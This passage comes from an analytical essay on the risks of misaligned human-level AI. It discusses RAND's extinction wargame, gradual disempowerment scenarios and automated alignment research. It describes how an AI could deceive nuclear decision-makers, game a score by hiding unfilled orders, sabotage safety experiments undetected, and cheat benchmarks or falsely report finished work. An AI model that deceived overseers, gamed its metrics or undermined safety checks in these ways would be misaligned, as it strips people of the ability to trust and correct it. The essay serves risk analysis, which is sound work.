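*Disease.* A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 800,000 survivors to 4,000, an AI would have to kill 199 of every 200. Vermeer still calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because he thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected. The main obstacle is that the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI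 could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's more tentative conclusion that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely by this route but could not rule it out.

*Climate.* Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat", which would count against its hypothesis, but added that it was unclear what AI would contribute. An industry large enough to make that much gas would also have to evade international monitoring until it finished.

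Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is especially demanding for human-level AI because, as the previous section explained, AIs that killed most people at today's level of automation would lose their power supply. In RAND's account, even an AI that didn't care about its own survival would have to keep running after society collapsed in order to find the remaining survivors. This requirement counts heavily against Byrnes's claim if "everyone" is meant literally, at least until robots can do most physical work.

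The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that the researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something vastly cleverer than themselves. This is a serious problem for conclusions about superintelligence, but much less so for human-level AI, because three capable researchers are a reasonable stand-in for an attacker of roughly human ability. However, they spent far less effort on the problem than a large group of copies of an AI could, and they might have missed something.

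The report also considers each route mainly on its own, though it acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* finds that extinction from any cause would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. Any estimate of the chance of extinction, high or low, is therefore uncertain.

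### Mass deaths are much easier

RAND's team studied only human extinction, so they would count an AI that killed 1% of humanity as having failed. That would be about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. The table lists the four requirements for extinction and whether an AI would need each one to kill people on that scale.

| Requirement | For extinction | For tens of millions of deaths |
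|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Needed | Not needed: the deaths could be a means to another goal, or a side effect that the AI accepts |
| Control over key physical systems | Needed | Needed in part, and people might supply it |
| Persuading or deceiving people | Needed until almost everyone is dead | Needed only until the attack is under way |
| Working without human maintainers | Needed | Not needed |

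The two requirements that no longer apply are the hardest for a human-level system to meet. An AI could cause tens of millions of deaths and still leave enough people alive to run the power stations it depends on.

An AI might also have a reason to stop short of killing everyone. A commenter on the post where Byrnes made his claim argues that an AI that saw humanity as a threat would only have to damage society enough to stop people interfering with it, and would then have no urgent need to find the last survivors.

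RAND's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but it described three ways in which AI might lead to their use. A government could deliberately give AI a part in its decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could gain unauthorised control if safeguards were weak. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, RAND's report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. Deception is the more worrying of the two for human-level AI because it requires no access to the weapons. But the people in charge of nuclear weapons have dealt with false alarms and hostile propaganda for decades, and an AI no more persuasive than a talented person would have to get past the same checks.

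The same critics argue that an AI could gain control of humanity with far fewer deaths. They cite the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. Once an AI was in control, they say, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

Conquerors rarely need to kill most of their opponents, but we can't infer from the bombing of Rotterdam how few deaths are enough to force a surrender. Germany had already invaded with a large army and was threatening to bomb other cities. The Dutch knew who was attacking them, how to surrender, and roughly what would happen if they did. A human-level AI without an army would first have to acquire a comparable threat and convince people that it could carry it out. This would be much harder than carrying out a single deadly attack, and people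 might disconnect computers in the meantime.

### When defenders' AI helps

All of these attacks would take place in a world where other people have AI too. If attackers and defenders improve together, the outcome may depend more on which side is ahead than on the attacker's absolute capability. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that AI systems pointed in the right direction are likely to be among our best tools against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. His company sells such systems, but the argument still deserves attention because it is strongest for software.

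Suppose a program has 1,000 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each have AI that independently finds the same share, *q*, of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. That comes to 1,000 × *q* × (1 − *q*) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws where the fixes are installed | Usable flaws where they are not |
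|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 100 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 90% | 90 | 900 |
| 99% | 10 | 990 |

The two sides are equally capable in every row, yet the number of usable flaws rises and then falls as both improve. So absolute capability matters even when neither side is ahead, and the danger is greatest in the middle. Being ahead also helps a great deal. If defenders find 99% of flaws and attackers find 90%, 9 flaws remain usable, but if those figures are swapped, 99 do.

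The right-hand column, where nobody installs the fixes, is more worrying because better AI on both sides helps only the attackers. Many hospitals, factories and water companies run old software that they can't easily update or switch off, so they would be in this column however good the defenders' AI became. They are also the places where a cyberattack is most likely to kill people.

Having AI as capable as the attacker's would protect defenders even less against disease. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, after clinical trials. Billions of people then had to wait for their doses. Designing the vaccine faster would have saved almost no time. AI might speed up trials and manufacturing and help detect an outbreak sooner, but the most dependable defences are physical,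 such as stocks of protective equipment, which somebody has to pay for in advance.

Defenders also need AI that they can trust. If the leading model is misaligned and the defenders are running copies of it, those copies might deliberately ignore an attack. The defenders could instead use a rival's model or an older one, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2. But these models might be weaker than the attacker, and the argument relies on the two sides being about equally capable. The argument is therefore strongest when several developers have systems of similar ability, at least some of them aligned or under control, and weakest when a single misaligned model is well ahead of all the others.

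Finally, people have to act on what their AI finds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants had to respond to an AI that had seized control of physical systems, which RAND says included robots, drones, and the controls for water and power supplies. The participants wanted rapid AI and cyber analysis, but also tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan drawn up before the crisis. OpenAI had plenty of capable AI in June 2026, yet after its staff traced an alert to the right cause, they advised that the test could carry on.

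## Harm that needs no attack

A misaligned system could also do widespread harm just by doing its work, with no break-in to detect or weapon to trace. Companies and governments would gradually get worse at giving people what they want, and people would find it increasingly hard to fix this.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But if you want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error is little use, because no quick measurement tells you whether you have succeeded. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks machine learning will widen this gap. His scenario then goes roughly like this:

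1. AI becomes extremely good at hitting targets that people can measure over a short time.
2. People use these targets as stand-ins for what they want. Companies aim for profit, for example, and police forces aim for fewer complaints.
3. The AI finds ways to hit the targets that defeat their purpose. A police system might reduce complaints by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining.
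4. People notice, choose better targets and ban the worst tricks. This works for a while.
5. The whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they use AI to correct it. That AI also aims for something measurable.
6. Human intentions no longer have much influence on where society is going.

People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for some of this time.

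The scenario requires only mild misalignment, but in a great many places. Reward hacking on the job is enough, and no system needs to want power. (Christiano's second scenario does involve systems that seek influence, and it ends in a sudden breakdown.)

People of ordinary ability already do serious damage by chasing a number. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded staff for getting customers to open extra accounts. Staff set up many fake ones. But other people of ordinary ability eventually caught them, and in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle investigations into its sales practices.

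This makes the last two steps less convincing for human-level AI. Christiano expects human reasoning to become weaker and weaker compared with the AI's, but skilled people can check the work of a system about as able as they are, at least if there isn't too much of it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from taking it back. That workforce would be 5,000 times as large as the 20 million copies at the top of the earlier estimate for the end of 2027.

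The first three steps could still be very expensive. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year. If misaligned AI produced a tenth of that, and 1% of its output only looked good, the loss would be $30 billion a year. This is about 20 times the threshold for bounded loss of control, although no single failure would come close to it.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story in which companies buy software that can do managers' jobs, and those that don't automate fall behind their competitors. The most automated companies make deals faster and begin to trade with one another in materials, construction and electricity. With robots that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of their employees have left with generous retirement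 packages.

At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. This also makes the web of companies hard to challenge in court, since courts applying competition law consider whether consumers are better off. Regulators can't follow payments between the companies in digital currencies. By the time everyone is certain that the companies don't serve humanity's long-term interests, their factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

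In Critch's second version of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up, countries with loose rules boom, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance. He wants to show that the details hardly matter as long as the competitive pressure remains. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will keep going if one of them wanders off. Similarly, fixing or shutting down a single AI wouldn't change the overall direction.

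Critics have objected that these systems must be seriously misaligned with their own companies, because shareholders want profits they can use, not endless production. They argue that an automated chief executive that truly served its shareholders would warn them about the danger and make sure they had food. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagines a board that regularly reviews its automated chief executive's decisions, finds that the reviews slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but they can't reach a deal. The AI follows its instructions, yet the company drifts further from what its board wants.

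That multiplication applies only if the small errors build on each other and nobody corrects any of them. The critics seem right that the ending requires more than slight misalignment. Feeding everyone would take a small share of such a productive economy's output, so a company that gave its owners' survival any real weight would pay for it. Critch's best answer is that companies aiming only to grow might pull ahead before anyone could afford to be generous. The ending also requires robots, which the definition of human-level AGI doesn't include, though such an AGI could automate the managers and engineers.

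### Losing influence to AI that does as it is told

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society even if every AI met the goals people gave it. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because these systems can't function without human work. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

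If AI does the work, this dependence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation in states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. They don't expect the economy, the state and culture to keep each other in check, because influence over one can weaken people's position in the others. For example, a company that profits from AI can spend the money on lobbying. A government can support people who have lost their jobs, but this leaves them reliant on a government that no longer needs their work.

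Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable while their share of economic power shrinks. For example, if people's income grows by 3% a year and the whole economy grows by 10%, after 30 years their income is 2.4 times as high, but their share of the economy is 14% of what it was. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent disempowerment or extinction.

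The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires competition that rewards whoever replaces people fastest and AI that keeps improving, but no misalignment in any individual AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped at human-level AGI, the argument would be much weaker. Suppose half of all wages pay for work at a computer. If AI took over that work, wages might fall from 60% to 30% of GDP. That would be an enormous shock, but builders, nurses and soldiers could still strike, pay taxes and refuse orders.

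### What people need in order to be in control

These accounts all describe people losing control, but not always to an AI. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. (They exclude goals that would come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise.) This has four requirements:

- People have to be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
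- They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then look again.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. A heater that can't keep a room warm in a blizzard doesn't have enough.
- The goals of the people and machines they rely on have to fit well enough with their own.

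Being in control of a food supply is different from keeping an AI within limits. A town that always has enough to eat is in control of its food supply, at least for now, even if it can't switch off its AI. A perfect off switch doesn't give the town that control if its shops are empty.

To see how each requirement can fail, imagine six supermarket chains that supply 1,000 shops in one region. They all use the same AI to take orders and schedule lorries. The chains want every town to have enough food, and they judge the AI by the share of orders it fills.

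The AI's goal turns out to differ from theirs. It fills 99% of orders from the 950 shops that are easy to reach, but only 60% from the 50 in remote towns. If all the shops order the same amount, its score, the share of recorded orders it fills, is about 97%. The AI learns to reject the remote shops' orders before they are recorded. Its score rises to 99%, and 50 towns get no deliveries.

Next, the control loop fails. Managers see nothing wrong, because a shop with no recorded orders has no unfilled ones either. Chin and colleagues describe a similar mistake by a bus company that cuts routes using data from its app, which few elderly passengers use. A manager eventually hears about the empty shelves and puts one town back on the schedule, but the AI makes a new plan overnight and drops the town again.

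The chains then consider switching the AI off, but they no longer have enough dispatchers to replace it. The region needs 20,000 deliveries a day, which the chains used to arrange with 800 dispatchers handling 25 each. The 40 who are left can arrange only 1,000, so switching off the AI would put 95% of the food supply at risk to help 5% of the shops.

The chains could instead give the AI a better target, such as the number of towns with enough food. But all six have to agree to any change, and serving remote towns is expensive. Each chain wants the others to pay, so they can't agree on a target.

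People have now lost control of the food supply in 50 towns, but no AI has gained control of it. The system has no goal for the region beyond its score, and a flood could wreck its schedule as easily as one made by people. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that AI can disrupt what people are trying to do without achieving anything for itself. In a real example they give, the automatic pricing systems of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million. Neither program was in charge of anything, and nobody could sell the book at that price.

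Chin and colleagues' claim seems right, but their definition of losing control is broad enough to include a broken thermostat. They acknowledge that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time, often without harm. The framework is therefore a good way to find weak points in a food supply or a hospital, but it doesn't help much in estimating how bad a failure would be.

### What misalignment adds

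Some of the harm in the example would have happened even with a perfectly aligned AI. To tell which harms misalignment caused, we can ask whether each would have happened if the AI had done what the chains intended. The AI cut off the remote towns against the chains' wishes, so misalignment caused that. The chains dismissed their dispatchers because software was cheaper, and would have done so with an aligned AI too. If the chains had also planned to abandon 20 of the 50 towns as unprofitable, misalignment would have caused the loss of only the other 30.

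The two kinds of harm make each other worse. Losing the dispatchers would matter much less if the AI were reliable, and the AI's fault would be only a nuisance if 800 dispatchers could take over for a week. An aligned system would also help people recover from disruption by telling the managers that 50 towns had stopped receiving food, whereas the misaligned system's score depended on the managers not finding out. This honesty may be the most important difference between gradual disempowerment with aligned AI and with misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues may be right that society could drift even if every system did its job, but people would be much more likely to notice if those systems reported honestly.

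### What the job market shows so far

The replacement of workers is the part of this harm that researchers can already measure, and they have found it on a small scale. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest update of a Stanford study, finds that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Wu, however, found no spike in graduate unemployment.

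Both findings could easily be true. Suppose a tenth of young graduates would normally work in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in those jobs would affect about 2% of young graduates. If three-quarters of them found other work, unemployment among young graduates would rise by only about half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from the rise in an ordinary bad year. The Stanford update, as its title indicates, doesn't find widespread displacement either.

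Neither result is evidence of misalignment, since an employer may hire fewer beginners because the AI does their work well. Hiring fewer beginners could still make a misaligned system harder to replace later. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon have. If companies stop training beginners now, in ten years they may have few experienced people who can do the work without AI, just as the supermarkets had too few dispatchers.

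The indirect effects of job losses could also be larger than the direct ones. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of political instability following mass unemployment. AI has not yet caused anything close to mass unemployment.

### The case for slow and correctable change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They argue that building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and that organisations are slower still to change how they work to make use of those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. They also note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They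 expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI, and they want institutions that can absorb shocks and correct mistakes as they appear.

Recent figures fit this view fairly well. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would reach 80% in about ten more years. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found faster growth among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of which were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

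Kulveit and colleagues are worried about slow change. Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who refuses to replace people with AI to lose out to competitors who do replace them, and a country that gives up the economic benefits to fall behind. Christiano likewise expects corrections to work for a while and then stop working. The average firm may also be a poor guide to the danger. In the supermarket example, six companies were enough to put a whole region's food supply under one system, but they would barely have affected the results of a national survey of firms.

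The Dutch benefits scandal, which Chin and colleagues mention, supports both sides. An algorithm wrongly flagged applicants for fraud, and the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had to repay sums that ruined them. The algorithm was only part of the cause, because the rules were harsh and officials applied them rigidly. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in 2021. The Netherlands did correct its mistake, but that took years, and compensation has cost billions of euros. That cost is in the same range as bounded loss of control, though the cause was different.

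How quickly people adopt AI therefore matters less than whether they can still reverse decisions they regret. This is not settled, and more evidence would help.

| What to watch | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The employment gap for young workers | It closes as they move into other work | It spreads to older workers and more occupations |
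| Wages as a share of GDP | They stay near 60% | They fall for many years, and new kinds of work don't reverse the fall |
| Faulty AI systems | Organisations find and fix them faster each year | Organisations know about faults but can't afford to fix them |
| Companies that limit their use of AI | They remain competitive | They lose customers or go bankrupt |
| Important business decisions | People make them and often overrule AI advice | AI makes most of them, and people rarely overrule it |

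The test in the second row is slow, since wages could hold up for years before falling. Economic growth wouldn't show which side is right, because both expect it. Christiano lists the appearance of prosperity among the easy targets that AI would learn to hit. Satisfaction surveys have the same problem if AI systems collect the answers or know that their owners will judge them by the results.

Evidence that doesn't come from the AI would be better. Inspectors could visit shops at random and look at the shelves. A hospital or supermarket chain could switch off its AI for a day each year and measure how much of its normal work the staff can still do. If the supermarket chains had done this while they still had 400 dispatchers, they would have found they could deliver only half the food without the AI, and they could have stopped dismissing dispatchers at that point.

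## Could a misaligned system still do useful work, and for how long?

The supermarket chains kept a faulty AI because they could no longer manage without it. Some AI safety researchers have a more hopeful reason to keep a misaligned human-level system running. It could help them make later systems safe. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* describes two opposing views of such a system, that it is deadly and that it is "a relatively safe firehose of alignment data" for researchers.

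### What each side has to assume

The post argues that misaligned human-level AI would be deadly. It assumes that AI improves only slowly after reaching human level, so the system has to do its damage without a superintelligent successor. Copies of the AI that seized control of their servers could test changes to their minds on spare copies until they found a way to become superintelligent. If that didn't work, they could run many fast virtual laboratories to develop nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) that could end the world.

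For this to happen, the system has to get free, find plenty of chips and keep its copies working towards the same goal. Simulated experiments also have to be good enough to replace real ones, which is probably the weakest assumption. A simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and somebody still has to build whatever the copies design.

The hopeful view needs just as many assumptions. The system has to stay where its developers put it, or do little harm if it gets out. It has to be good at research, and people have to be able to tell its good work from its bad work. AI also has to stay at human level long enough for the work to matter. Only the first assumption is about how dangerous the system is, so proving that human-level AI couldn't kill everyone wouldn't be enough to show that it would help.

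A misaligned system would also need to run at a reasonable speed to be much use as either an attacker or a researcher. One commenter on the post expects developers to train human-level AI long before they can run it that fast.

A misaligned system can provide some alignment data without cooperating, because researchers can study how it misbehaves. For example, investigators learned a good deal from the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This may be the most dependable benefit of a misaligned system. But the Hugging Face data came from a break-in at a real company, and a more capable system might leave fewer records.

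### The plan to automate alignment research

The hopeful side wants more than records of misbehaviour. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form:

1. Build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that they aren't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
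2. Use these agents to gather evidence that the next, slightly more capable generation isn't scheming either. Let the agents do a larger share of the research each time.
3. Hand over the main responsibility for the research once agents are better than people at every part of it.

Each generation therefore assesses whether the next can be trusted, all the way up to superintelligence, and errors can add up. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of ten in a row all being right would be only about 60%.

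The first step excludes only some misaligned systems. Bowkis and colleagues' definition of scheming doesn't cover isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking, so the coding assistant that faked 15 repairs could still be used in the plan. A system waiting for a chance to seize power could be used only if it fooled the people who checked it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, thinks the approach is unsound. MIRI's *The Problem* warns against using unaligned AI for work as complex as alignment research. It also points out that an AI buried underground with no connection to anyone would be safe but useless. Human-level AI presents a milder version of this tradeoff between safety and usefulness. A company could cut its research agents off from the internet and accept only written reports from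 them. This would make escape much harder, but the company would still have to decide whether to believe the reports.

### Sabotage

If the first check fails and the agents are scheming, they could deliberately undermine the research with very little sabotage. Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments on its successor, does 99 of them honestly, and spoils the one that would have revealed a hidden goal. A reviewer who repeats ten experiments chosen at random has a 10% chance of including the spoiled one, and even then might take the sabotage for an ordinary mistake.

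Bowkis and colleagues describe a mistake that would serve this purpose. An agent writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name. The model taking the test might see the name, realise what the test is for and behave well. They present this as an innocent mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, but a saboteur could make it on purpose, and the reviewer might not be able to tell the difference.

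The history of scientific fraud suggests that people can take years to catch a saboteur who is no smarter than they are. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for dozens of papers over many years before three young researchers reported him in 2011. His colleagues were experts, but they trusted him and rarely asked to see the raw data. Reviewers would have less reason to trust an AI and could record everything it did, but they would also have far more of its work to read.

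### Careless work that passes inspection

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute focus more on the case where no agent is attempting sabotage. They think the research could still convince everyone that a dangerous system was safe. Their argument depends on distinguishing crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good.

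Writing a program that sorts a list is a crisp task, because anyone can run it on a thousand lists and see whether it works. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is also fairly crisp, since developers can train a model, measure its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and try again. Neither kind of test is perfect, as the faked repairs showed, but people usually notice a bad result quickly.

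Alignment researchers want to know whether a system would do something terrible if it had the chance. They can't safely give it that chance, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, the system's internal workings, or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about what the system would do. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is often systematically wrong.

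People make mistakes on these tasks too. But there are several reasons why an AI's mistakes could be harder to find:

- As with the coding assistant's tricks, training leaves the errors that reviewers miss.
- Some of the errors may be unlike any that a person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so they are poor at checking each other.
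- Agents can produce more research than people have time to read.

Current models sometimes misreport their work when a task is hard enough. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Such failures would probably be harder to recognise on an open research question, where nobody knows in advance whether an answer exists.

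People can draw the wrong conclusion from correct papers if they treat the papers as independent when they aren't. Suppose researchers begin with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models think, and together provide no more evidence than one, the probability falls only to 33%.

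Scientists usually correct such errors eventually. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments showed otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a company that believes an over-optimistic assessment may deploy the dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This argument is much more convincing for superintelligence than for human-level AI. If people wrongly cleared a human-level system, it might do billions of dollars of damage, but in most cases they would survive and could learn from the mistake. The human-level period may be the last time people can correct a serious mistake after making it.

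### Ten problems with a score

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an encouraging test of automated alignment research. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix one fault at a time in a small AI model. The ten faults included deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and saw its score on three to five benchmarks. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

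The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Without these checks, an agent could have simply taught the model to pass particular tests. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement didn't carry over to other situations.

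Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each agent, five agents would have cost about $130 in that time, not counting the chips. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

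The comparison favored the agents. They could see their results and improve their methods, while the researchers had to submit ideas without testing them. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with only about four human ideas for each fault, so the agents would probably have had the best result even if they were no better at the task. On three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero, so any higher score would have won. Chen and colleagues accept that it wasn't a direct comparison, and suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

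The agents cheated too, though not often. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it might have had the same blind spots. A scheming agent would also try hard to avoid detection, which Chen and colleagues say their agents didn't do.

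Their last experiment was the closest to the plan for superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of its normal alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated behavioural test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but the test covered only the same ten faults, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Reward hacking and deception were on the list because people already knew about them. Agents that work by raising benchmark scores can't target an unknown fault, because no benchmark exists for it.

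### Two problems without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different sort of assignment. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the results.

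Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was good. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help, which surprised most of the project's collaborators who had made predictions. But they lacked judgement. One agent planned to explore for about two days but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents spent less than half their budgets, even though they could see that their papers weren't good enough.

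One question was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The same leap would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where an agent might try six tests for a hidden goal, find nothing and report that there is no hidden goal.

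Nguyen caught the error, but had already spent months on the same question, which most people who review an AI's safety research won't have done. The agent's own automated reviewer had also caught it, but the agent responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats when it should have started again. AI reviewers could therefore help human ones, but it's too early to rely on them. Neither paper deserved to pass, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

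Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents were quick to give up exciting claims when the results contradicted them. This is slight evidence against sabotage, at least by this model, and it suggests that an AI can do poor research without having bad motives.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with stronger models.

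Across the two studies, the same model did good work when it had a score to improve and poor work when it had to decide what would count as an answer. So a misaligned human-level system could probably be useful for crisp tasks, even to people who didn't trust it, because they could check the results. But the plan to align superintelligence also depends on it doing fuzzy tasks, which require trust. A human-level AGI would by definition be better at fuzzy tasks than Opus 4.8. That would solve the problem of bad judgement, but it would also make it harder for people to notice if the system was misleading them.

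### Would AI stay at human level?

The research, however good, has to be ready before much stronger systems arrive. MIRI expects AI to stay at human level only briefly. In Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as brain cells can fire. Developers can also redesign a program or connect more chips to it, whereas evolution had to fit a growing brain through the human birth canal. AI systems could help with the redesign, and each improvement would make the next one easier.

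Go was an unusually quick case, though. A chess computer beat a grandmaster in 1988, but none won a match against the world champion until 1997. AI has spent several years within the human range at writing essays and computer code. If general ability followed the same pattern, AI might stay at human level for years.

Some critics who share much of MIRI's concern think those years would change the whole problem. Superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had human-level AI. Company staff, governments and the public would have seen what such systems do. Researchers could study misaligned systems fairly similar to the ones they feared, and defenders would have capable AI of their own. These critics think an argument for catastrophe that goes straight from today's AI to superintelligence leaves out a period that could decide the outcome.

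MIRI argues that a system too weak to overpower people has good reason to behave, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger one would do. People would therefore have to get alignment right on "the first critical try", whether they had prepared for a week or ten years.

This difficulty is real, but it doesn't make the preparation worthless. Ten years would give researchers many chances to learn which methods fail, and some of the failures would probably resemble the ones that matter. The critics are clearly right about the harm from human-level AI itself, since every extra year at human level would add to it, whatever came next.

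### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best current attempt to measure the feedback loop. In it, economists and AI researchers asked under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or chips. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee continued acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find.

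They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The loop then works like this:

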